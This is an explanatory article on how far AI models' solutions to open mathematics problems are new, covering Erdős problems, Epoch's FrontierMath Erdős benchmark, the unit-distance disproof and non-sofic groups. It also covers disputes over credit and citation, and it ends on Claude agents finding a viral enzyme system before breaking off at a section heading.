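Problem 333 was harder to interpret because the model presented a solution without citing an earlier one. The claim that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved the problem briefly drew attention on social media. Feng and colleagues, most of whom work at or with Google DeepMind, had already run their own agent on the problem. It had found the answer in a 1977 paper, and they corrected the claim. A reader who saw only GPT-5.2 Pro's answer could not have told whether the model had worked it out or remembered it.

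Google's agent solved problem 397 in December 2025 with a simple counterexample. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's proof system Aristotle, later found the same one. Mathematicians then noticed that the problem was a variant of a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone searching the research literature would be unlikely to look there, but a model may well have been trained on the question, since collections of competition problems are plentiful online.

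In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to prove problem 281, in number theory. The mathematician Terence Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem while a new database reveals…*. Within weeks Feng and colleagues counted it among the results that were redundant with the literature. Tao had also said that the model's proof was "rather different" from earlier proofs, though these might have influenced it. The theorem was therefore already known, but the model had apparently not copied the published proof, and Feng and colleagues still list 281 among the problems that AI solved autonomously.

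Problem 728 is the opposite case. Feng and colleagues know of no earlier solution, so GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of January 2026 appears to be the first. But Kevin Barreto, a co-author who was partly responsible for that result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. The proofs of 728 and two related problems, 401 and 729, appear to draw on work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who wrote his own paper on these questions after the model's proofs came out. The proof of a fourth problem, 205, resembles a rough argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted in the website's discussion thread. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes problem 728 as open but minor, and the January results in general as low-hanging fruit.

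Problem 728 is the more useful of the two cases for sceptics because its result was new to humanity but its method was mostly old, as they would expect from a system that recombines known ideas. The case also shows how much judging a proof's novelty depends on having someone who knows the related papers.

### Google's run over 700 problems

From December 2 to 9, 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems that the website then marked as open. Aletheia, which checks its own proofs in ordinary mathematical language, returned 212 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly cut these to 27 candidates, and a smaller group of experts examined those in detail.

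Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct, but 50 of the correct ones answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask. Most often Aletheia had read a technical term in a valid but unintended sense, because nobody had given it the website's conventions. In other cases the website or Erdős had left something out, which made the problem too easy. The flaw in problem 75 was in one of Erdős's papers, from which the website had copied the statement accurately.

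This left 13 meaningful answers. In the version of their paper dated February 2, 2026, Feng and colleagues sort them by provenance:

| Category | Meaning | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found the first known correct solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | Aletheia found the first known solution to one part of a problem | 654, 935, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Aletheia produced a solution, and people later found another in the literature | 397, 659, 1089 |
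| Literature identification | Aletheia found that someone had already published a solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Feng and colleagues claim novelty only for their answers to the first five problems in the table. The count fell from nine as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and they call it an upper bound that others may lower further. Working out what was already known and whether each answer addressed the intended problem took them longer than checking the mathematics.

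The three rediscoveries are the hardest to classify. Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had taken a solution directly from a published source. But the logs would not show whether the model had absorbed a solution in pretraining, from the original paper or a text that drew on it, and reproduced it without identifying the source. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". A proof checker can't detect it, because a remembered proof is as valid as a new one.

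They also doubt that the five new solutions are new in any strong sense. They find it highly plausible that mathematicians reached the same results years ago, perhaps as special cases of general theorems, but did not think them worth publishing. The experts think none of the five would make a research paper on its own, and that some are at the level of a graduate exercise. The solution to 652 follows immediately from published results. The solution to 1051 is the most interesting. The team could not trace it to any earlier human argument, although it uses the classical idea of applying a criterion of Kurt Mahler's to the tail of an infinite series. People later worked with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think to generalise it into a research paper.

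### Success rates

The 13 meaningful answers are 1.9% of the 700 problems, and the two complete solutions with no known precedent are 0.3%. The Decoder reports a success rate of one to two percent, with successes clustered among the easier problems, in a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that tracks attempts on Erdős problems, including failures. A formal proof-search agent by Tsoukalas and colleagues resolved nine of the 353 Erdős statements that volunteers and researchers had translated into a machine-checkable form, or 2.5%, though some of these were variants or parts of a problem.

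Low success rates make it easier to attribute a success to luck or an easy problem, especially when people publish only their successes. But low rates do not show that the successes were copies. Tao warned in January 2026 that people rarely report negative results, while positive ones spread widely.

Tao also started a wiki that records AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It has separate categories for solutions that a model produced largely by itself, joint work by people and models, literature searches, and formalizations, which translate a proof into code that a computer can check. For the models' own solutions, it also records whether a search has found comparable earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls the wiki an observational register of varied activity and counts problems separately from entries, because one problem can appear in several rows. The wiki is therefore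 useful for checking the status of a particular proof, but not for calculating a success rate.

### Problems whose solutions nobody had published

One way to rule out copying is to ask for a proof that exists but has never been public. A group of mathematicians including Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams did this in a project called First Proof, which released one batch of problems in February 2026 and another in June. The problems came from the contributors' own research, and the contributors had already solved them with short proofs that they had neither published nor posted online. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that every problem therefore has a solution and that the organisers know roughly how hard each one is.

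For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, so no company could select its best attempts or guide its model towards an answer. The systems submitted 39 proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Thirty expert referees reviewed them as they would for a journal. Two or three referees read each proof, without knowing which system had written it, and they could ask for minor or major revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

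Seven out of ten is far above the rates for the Erdős problems, but the tasks were easier in one respect because a person had already found a short proof for each. The figure also counts a problem if any one of the four systems passed. First Proof is valuable for the question of provenance because its referees assessed novelty and the accuracy of citations, which an automatic checker cannot do, as well as correctness. But these judgments are subjective, and the organisers would have to recruit referees again for every new system.

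### Sixty-eight open problems and a training cutoff

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, chose problems that nobody had solved. It asked Bloom to pick the open Erdős problems he considered most interesting and difficult, and he selected 68 conjectures, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. Each solution had to be one that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Adamczewski and Bloom count an OpenAI model's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 among the notable earlier successes.

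A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A program called Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the statement Epoch set, adds no extra assumptions and passes Lean's proof checker. This rules out the easy successes that came from misread problems in Google's run, provided the Lean statements are right. Bloom checked the 18 statements that AI translated into Lean for Epoch, and the other 50 came from an existing library.

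The agent has no network access. It has mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 preprints in pure mathematics, none dated after 2022. It can try each conjecture only once and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours.

Nobody knew of a solution to any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, so a model with an earlier training cutoff cannot have read one. As solutions spread, later models could encounter them in training. Epoch therefore plans to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

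Epoch published its first results in September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third, problem 1, but Epoch had tracked its spending at another model's lower prices because OpenAI had not yet announced Astra's. At the real prices that solution cost $405, which was over the limit, so Epoch left it out of the score.

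Epoch also ran Astra with larger budgets and different agent set-ups, but these runs do not count towards the benchmark. All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, and Astra solved five conjectures at least once across them.

| Problem | What Erdős and others asked | Astra's result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 |
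| 74 | Can a network that is always close to two-colourable, however slowly the number of exceptions grows, need infinitely many colours? | No, if the number grows slowly enough | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | For n whole numbers, does the number of primes that divide sums of two of them grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Does every network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 |
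| 571 | Is every fraction from 1 up to 2 the growth exponent for some forbidden two-sided network? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every selection gives a different total. It asks whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the set 1, 2 and 4, for example, the largest number is half of 2³. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

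Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. The low score probably understates what the models can do in mathematics, since an agent has to both find an argument and write it in Lean. The human-readable proof of the unit-distance result was 18 pages long, but a formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on.

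By October 29, 2026, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The count includes solutions by outsiders, whether or not they used AI, so 17 out of 68 is not a model's score. Two of the 17 came from the official run in September, and three more came from Epoch's additional attempts at that time. Many of the problems were solved at once in October, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs.

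The distinction matters because Epoch's controls apply only to its own runs. As of October 29, the latest published cutoff of any model Epoch had evaluated was June 2026, before any of the 17 solutions. For a solution from outside Epoch, observers usually do not know how many problems the system attempted, how much help people gave it or what it could look up. Adamczewski and Bloom list these gaps among the reasons for building the benchmark.

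### Copied solutions and borrowed techniques

These controls nearly rule out a copied solution for the conjectures that Astra solved in Epoch's runs. They still depend on the claim that no solution existed, and that claim was wrong for many problems on the same website a year earlier. But the forgotten solutions of 2025 were mostly to obscure problems. Specialists have published many partial results on the Erdős–Sós conjecture (problem 548) and on problem 571, so a complete proof of either would have been hard to overlook.

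Astra's four proofs of problem 126 use three distinct arguments, and its six disproofs of problem 74 also use three, as far as Adamczewski and Bloom could tell from a first look. This is some further evidence that the model was not reciting, since a model reciting one stored proof would more likely have repeated it. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, which could mean that the model relied on the same material both times or that the problem has one natural approach.

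The controls do not rule out borrowed techniques, and Epoch did not intend them to. The models' training text includes mathematicians' partial results on these problems and the standard tools for working on them, and the agents also have the offline library. The library may matter less than it seems, since Adamczewski and Bloom report that giving agents the same collection of papers made no difference to their accuracy on OEIS Open, a similar test with 492 conjectures about number sequences. This fits the finding that machine-learning agents rarely looked for existing methods during a run, and it suggests that most of what agents borrow comes from pretraining.

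Adamczewski and Bloom say that solving an open problem does not guarantee a new idea. Solutions often arrange existing techniques in a new way, and even a famous problem may yield to a small change that everyone had missed. Bloom expected that solutions to the problems he chose would very likely contain important new ideas, because so many people had already tried the obvious variations. That is a reasonable prediction about the problems, but it doesn't establish whether the proofs contain new ideas.

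The five proofs are mixed evidence so far. The proofs of problem 126 are short and use elementary methods. The proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture is also short, and Bloom calls it surprisingly elegant. It counts the orderings of a network's points in two ways and compares the totals. Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the oldest methods in combinatorics, so the components look familiar, although nobody had combined them to prove this conjecture since 1962. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five. In September 2026 he wrote that people would need some time to understand it properly, including how it relates to the large body of earlier work on the problem.

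## Erdős problem 1196: old tools applied where nobody had tried them

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture about whole numbers that Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi made in the 1960s and that Bloom's website lists as problem 1196. Many earlier problems turned out to have forgotten solutions, but that is unlikely here because specialists had published partial results on the conjecture for decades. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) compared the proof with earlier work. Its ingredients were old, but nobody seems to have combined them in this way before.

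The eight co-authors include Terence Tao, Jared Lichtman, who held the previous record on the problem, and Liam Price, who got the proof from the model. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes Price as a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training who sent a single prompt. The paper's account is not wholly independent of OpenAI, since Boris Alexeev gives the company as his address and Kevin Barreto was about to join it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. But any specialist can check the paper's claims about the older literature.

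### The conjecture

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The numbers 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, and so do all the primes. A set that contains both 3 and 12 is not primitive. Mathematicians measure the size of a primitive set A by adding up one term for each of its numbers, where log is the natural logarithm:

f(A) = the sum of 1/(n log n) over all n in A

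For 6, 10 and 15 the terms are about 0.093, 0.043 and 0.025, which add up to 0.161. The same sum over all whole numbers from 2 upward is infinite, but Erdős proved in 1935 that it stays below a fixed limit for every primitive set. The primes give about 1.637, and Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set has a larger sum.

Small numbers contribute most to these totals, and problem 1196 concerns sets without them. The conjecture is that if every number in A is at least x, f(A) can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. The 1 cannot be lowered, because the sum for the set of numbers with exactly k prime factors approaches 1 as k increases. Before April, the best bound was Lichtman's, about 1.399.

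### Two walks down the divisors

The proof uses a random walk that starts at a large number and at each step divides the current number by one of its factors. A walk might visit 60, 12, 4, 2 and 1, for example. Each number on the walk divides all the numbers before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one number from the walk.

The probabilities that the walk visits each member of A add up to the average number of members it visits, which cannot exceed 1. If the walk visits every large n with probability at least c/(n log n), for some constant c, then c × f(A) is at most 1, so f(A) is at most 1/c. Finding a walk with c close to 1 would therefore prove the conjecture.

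A walk from a single starting number visits only that number's divisors. To reach all numbers, mathematicians can spread the starting point over many numbers or run the walk in reverse, from 1 upward, with matching probabilities.

Alexeev and colleagues found that much of the earlier work on primitive sets had in effect used a walk that always divides by the largest prime factor, though nobody had described it as a walk. The walk they drew from GPT-5.4 Pro's output goes from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. Λ is the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool of number theory, which equals log p if q is a prime p or a power of p, and zero otherwise. The probabilities add up to 1 because the values of Λ over all divisors of n add up to log n, which restates the uniqueness of prime factorisation.

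From 12, the two walks behave as follows:

| Next number | Always divide by the largest prime factor | Divide by q with probability Λ(q)/log n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (divide by 2) | 0 | log 2 / log 12 = 0.279 |
| 3 (divide by 4) | 0 | log 2 / log 12 = 0.279 |
| 4 (divide by 3) | 1 | log 3 / log 12 = 0.442 |

The first walk visits some numbers too often and others too rarely. It reaches n with probability about 0.56/(n log P) when run upward from 1, where P is the largest prime factor of n. This probability is about seven times 1/(n log n) for 1,024, which is a power of 2, but only a little more than half of 1/(n log n) for the nearby prime 1,021. The bound depends on the worst case, so c is 0.56 and f(A) is at most about 1.78. Lichtman's more refined argument reduced this to 1.399.

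The second walk also tends to divide by large primes, but it does not have to. It reaches n with a probability that depends only on the size of n, so the probabilities for 1,021 and 1,024 are almost the same. That probability is roughly (1 − 1.15/log n)/(n log n). The 1.15/log n term goes to zero as n grows, so c approaches 1 and the conjecture follows.

In the discussion thread on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, one contributor explained why only the size of n matters. The chance of stepping from nq down to n is Λ(q)/log(nq), which depends on the factors of q but not those of n. Under the older rule, the walk steps from nq to n only if q is the largest prime factor of nq, which depends on the factors of n.

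### How much of the proof was old

Most of the parts are old. A Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state, is a basic concept in probability. Mathematicians had already used random chains to bound this kind of set. In 1966 David Lubell gave a short proof of a theorem about families of sets in which none contains another, and one can read it as a walk that removes randomly chosen elements one at a time. Alexeev and colleagues see their arguments as generalisations of Lubell's.

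The new step was to choose the von Mangoldt function as the source of the probabilities and apply the walk to divisors. Recombination describes this best, since every piece has a documented source. But nobody appears to have written down this walk before, so someone who counts the walk itself as a component could call it new. As with the machine-learning methods, the number of new components depends on how finely one divides the proof.

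Price's published conversation contains only a summary of the reasoning that led GPT-5.4 Pro to the walk. According to a contributor who read the summary, the model soon thought of using a random chain, dropped the idea, looked for counterexamples and then came back to the chain. The von Mangoldt function does not appear in the summary. Another user later asked the model where its steps had come from, and the contributor found the answer inconclusive on the most important steps.

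Mathematicians in the thread also debated whether the model was lucky. One had tried similar walks, including one that divides by a single prime at each step. His formula for that walk contained extra factors that depended on how n factorises, so it did not settle the problem directly, and he called the model "lucky" to have found the approach that worked. Another replied that the von Mangoldt walk succeeds for a structural reason, but he also suspected some luck, given how often AI systems fail on similar problems. A third had asked a related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to reverse-engineer the proof. That model strongly favoured log n as the denominator because the sums would not simplify otherwise, and the von Mangoldt function is then close to the only natural choice. If GPT-5.4 Pro worked the same way, it found the walk by looking for algebra that simplifies, as people often do.

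### What people did with the proof

GPT-5.4 Pro took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder. The paper by Alexeev and colleagues appeared about three weeks later. Tao distinguishes between generating, verifying and digesting a proof in his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (What's new, 2026). He writes that the first two went very quickly, while the third still needed experts. He also notes that the AI-assisted proofs contained the decisive change of walk, but not in the form the paper presents. People identified the older walk in the literature, compared the two and developed the general method.

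That method settled or simplified several other questions, with varying amounts of help from AI:

| Result | Status before | Role of AI in the first version of the new proof |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196 | open | autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Problem 1217, on long chains of numbers that each divide the next | open | similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Problem 164, that the primes have the largest sum of all primitive sets | proved by Lichtman | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted; people supplied the downward walk and suggested the key inequalities |
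| Banks–Martin conjecture, revised to allow only odd primes | open | an early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
| Among primitive sets of even numbers, the set {2} has the largest sum | open | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |

The new proof for problem 164 is shorter than Lichtman's. Przemek Chojecki used similar ideas on problem 858, but he could not do it in one prompt. On Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858*, he calls his note the messy result of exchanges with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro. Alexeev and colleagues could not use the method to recover the best known constant in a classical inequality about primitive sets, and they see no useful walk for a version of the problem that allows non-integers.

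The method spread further than one would expect of a trick that happens to fit a single problem. But it spread because people recognised what it was, and their contribution makes it hard to say how much insight the original output contained.

### A counterexample in the plane

In May 2026, about a month after the 1196 proof, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more pairs, equal to n raised to a power that exceeds 1 but falls towards 1 as n grows. He conjectured that the power falls towards 1 for every arrangement.

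The model constructed arrangements for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the excess is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. An excess this small makes no visible difference to any set of points a person could draw, but any fixed excess disproves the conjecture. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) soon improved on OpenAI's result with an explicit exponent.

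Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These belong to a number field, a system made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. The model's construction uses an infinite sequence of number fields of increasing degree, where the degree is roughly the number of independent directions in a field. It uses many numbers of absolute value 1 from each field. It then treats the field's integers, suitably scaled, as a regular lattice in a high-dimensional space, keeps the lattice points in a bounded region and projects them onto the plane. Two points that differ by one of the numbers of absolute value 1 end up one unit apart, and the number of these pairs grows fast enough as the degree rises to keep the power above 1.

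The parts were familiar here too. Golod and Shafarevich had shown how to build suitable sequences of fields, and researchers had used such sequences for error-correcting codes and sphere packing. The method for finding the numbers of absolute value 1 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues describe the growing degree as a new ingredient, although others had used growing sequences of number fields in different combinatorial problems.

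Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why specialists were unlikely to take this step. The natural way to generalise the grid is to fix one number field and take more and more of its points. That gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields whose degree stays bounded. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but called it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails after a lot of work. He thinks AI systems may have an edge because they can explore such approaches for longer without being overwhelmed. He also warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

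According to Bloom, finding the construction would have required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be useful, and know enough class field theory to finish the argument. Each of these is unusual, and the combination is very rare. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the people who studied the model's solution could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying it. Without that solution, though, nobody had a reason to assemble such a group.

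Timothy Gowers proposes a rough measure of a proof's difficulty: the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For the unit-distance result, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. A later one, suggested by Sawin, would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain primes bounded. The full list seems fairly short to Gowers. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

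Arul Shankar is more generous and concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. He bases this partly on the model's reasoning, which in this case includes the turning point, where the model suggests that the enormous degree of some constructions might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". After trying a wide range of ideas, the model settled on this one and pursued it methodically. This is better evidence of a deliberate choice than anything in the published summary for problem 1196. But the model may have encountered the idea in a neighbouring field where letting the degree grow is a known technique.

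### The non-sofic group and the dispute over credit

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems by its Astra model. The best-known one in algebra concerned groups, which are collections of operations that can be done one after another and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes, breaking its rules at only a tiny fraction of points. Mathematicians had wondered since about 1999 whether every group is sofic, and Astra found one that is not.

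The proof depends on a proposition about a large group that contains a smaller one, J. Under certain conditions, the large group can be sofic only if J is LEF, meaning that every finite part of J's multiplication table also occurs in some finite group. For J, Astra chose Thompson's group V, which is not LEF, and found a large group that meets the conditions and is therefore not sofic.

*A torsion-free non-sofic group* (Fournier-Facio, 2026) analyses this proof. The proposition depends on work by Gábor Kun in 2016 and by Kun and Andreas Thom in 2019. It is difficult to apply because one condition requires a form of rigidity called property (T), which groups similar to Thompson's almost never have. Astra solved this by using matrices over an algebraic system called the binary Leavitt algebra, a choice Fournier-Facio calls clever. Other mathematicians had already proved that these matrices have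 property (T), and two had noticed the link between Leavitt algebras and Thompson's groups by 2004.

To find out which part mattered most, he built a different non-sofic group from the same proposition, using only tools he had known before the announcement. The rest of his argument was fairly standard, so he concludes that the proposition is the key novelty. He thinks specialists who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved it but might never have thought to state it. The earlier result has countless possible stronger versions, many of them false or useless, and a model can try a great many of them.

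The dispute over credit began when OpenAI announced that its ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI removed the claim about the non-sofic group on August 3. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports a more serious complaint about another of the ten results, a better estimate of how densely balls can fill a high-dimensional space. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof relied on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016 and presented it as new, which he considers effectively plagiarism. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

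The group-theory case is milder. Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians tried to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper and blames the publicity around it. Thom, whose work the proof builds on, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Within a week, he and Kun used the new proposition to give a more robust construction of non-sofic groups.

Missing citations are weak evidence about where a proof came from. Wood points out that when a person fails to cite a closely related paper, colleagues assume the person did not know it. A model has probably been trained on the paper, but that does not show it used the paper in a given proof. The Miller case is stronger because the argument was specific and in print, though a short argument may arise twice independently.

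### Why examples suit machines

Gowers returned to the subject in a post of August 12, 2026, described in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. He calls the August results extraordinarily impressive and says that models can prove difficult general statements. But almost all of the most famous problems they have solved came down to finding a counterexample to a general claim.

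Gowers lists eight ways mathematicians search for examples. Broad knowledge and many attempts help with several of them, such as trying standard objects, building an object step by step or choosing one at random. Others require judgement about whether a line of work is getting anywhere, such as leaving parts of an object undefined until the proof requires a choice, or trying to prove the opposite to see where the attempt fails. Gowers calls this judgement a "nose" and thinks models have less of it. When he works with GPT-5.6 Pro, he often gets a claimed reduction of the problem to a narrower one, and after five of these he can see no obvious progress.

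He suggests two causes. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so training text contains little about which ideas mathematicians abandoned and why. And a system that can quickly try everything gains little from learning what to skip. He proposes penalising models during training for exploring too many dead ends. He expects models to overcome this weakness, and his test of whether they have is a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying.

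The proof of Problem 1196 fits Gowers's account better than the wording of the conjecture suggests, though he does not make this argument. GPT-5.4 Pro proved a statement about all primitive sets, but Tao's post on What's new explains that the problem has an equivalent form, in which the task is to exhibit a single random process that visits every number often enough. The model's contribution was to find that process. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) sorts the recent results in a similar way, into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

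Like Tao, who warned about unreported failures, Wood warns that the unit-distance result does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

### The October manuscripts

Early responses to the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 each deal with a single result. One concerns hyperbolic groups, whose geometry resembles negatively curved space. On October 7 Harjas Sandhu used AI to obtain a non-sofic hyperbolic group from an OpenAI proof, apparently number 252 in the release. Sandhu and Thom then rewrote the argument to make it readable and remove unnecessary steps (*An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, 2026). They call their paper a commentary on OpenAI's.

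They credit several ingredients to OpenAI's proof, including a crucial interpolation argument. The mathematician Ian Agol then told them that earlier work by Zeev Dvir was relevant to it. As with the August group, specialists treated the result as a breakthrough and soon found a connection to older work. Other researchers are already building on it, and *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) analyses both OpenAI's group and Sandhu and Thom's.

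A model's first proof can change a lot before publication. In a long session on October 6, Astra gave one of the researchers a proof that Thompson's group F, a relative of V, is sofic. According to *Thompson's groups are sofic* (2026), that argument was weaker than the published one and gave no effective control over how finite rearrangements approximate the group. The researchers kept one of its constructions and developed the final proof themselves.

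### Whether human proofs would pass the same test

Mathematicians largely agree that the components of these proofs were mostly in print and the combinations mostly new, but they disagree about whether choosing the combination counts as insight. Scientific American's report on the credit dispute attributes the non-sofic result to superhuman patience in assembling puzzle pieces. Patience explains how a model can make many attempts, but the model must still recognise the one that works. That is often easier in mathematics, where a failed proof usually breaks at a definite step, than in machine-learning research, where agents kept refining original but useless methods.

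A stricter test would accept only proofs with an unprecedented component, and many respected human proofs would fail it. In *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, Lichtman (2022) presents his proof as a refinement of an earlier argument and traces its inspiration to Erdős's 1935 work. Journals do not demand more, as Gowers's willingness to accept the unit-distance paper shows. Daniel Litt, another of the nine who studied that paper, names two well-known conjectures that people settled with short, clever arguments: the finite-field Kakeya conjecture, proved by Dvir, and the sensitivity conjecture, proved by Hao Huang. He thinks such cases have been rare and expects AI to uncover quite a few more.

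Some human proofs do better, such as Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a problem closely related to unit distances, on how many different distances n points must have. Their proof brought unexpected tools into the field that led to solutions of many other problems. Gowers suspects that an expert would have needed a much longer list of hints to find their proof than to find the model's counterexample. He calls this speculation, and he doubts that anyone could identify a mathematical ability that people have and models lack entirely. He thinks the remaining difference is almost certainly one of degree.

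## Two biology discoveries whose origin was disputed

The disputes over credit for OpenAI's proofs mostly concerned publicly available papers. In biology, researchers may know a result for years before publishing it, and a company's model may have had access to their unpublished work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses. A researcher in Copenhagen replied that he had studied the system for four years and had discussed it with Claude. In February 2025 a Google system had taken two days to propose a hypothesis that a London laboratory had reached through years of unpublished experiments.

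### What Claude was given and what it found

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend themselves against phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and some phages carry their own. Anthropic formed a biology research group in spring 2026. The company's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the group's first result as Claude's discovery, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

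The company's preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search through 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Agents running on the model Claude Mythos 5 had one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the brief included looking for undescribed partner genes beside the enzyme's gene but did not mention repeated DNA.

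*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input. One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

The discovery came from a side task in which a supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of enzymes. That agent loaded the DNA as a long string of the letters A, C, G and T and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

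Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short repeat. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. CRISPR arrays store a set of RNA guides. But ART lacks the *cas* genes found near CRISPR arrays, and its repeats are 120 to 220 letters apart, compared with about 30 in CRISPR.

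The laboratory evidence is limited. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists put the array into the bacterium *E. coli*, which produced small RNAs from it. They also reanalysed another group's 2022 data on infection by the phage SA1, in which the array's RNAs made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a republished CNN report, says that Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

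The agent used an old method. Biologists first noticed CRISPR itself as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, and Yoon and colleagues point out that many discoveries began with a researcher noticing something unusual in sequences. They claim that the agents could do this on a scale that human experts cannot. Only the object that Claude found could be new to humanity here.

### Who knew about the enzyme system

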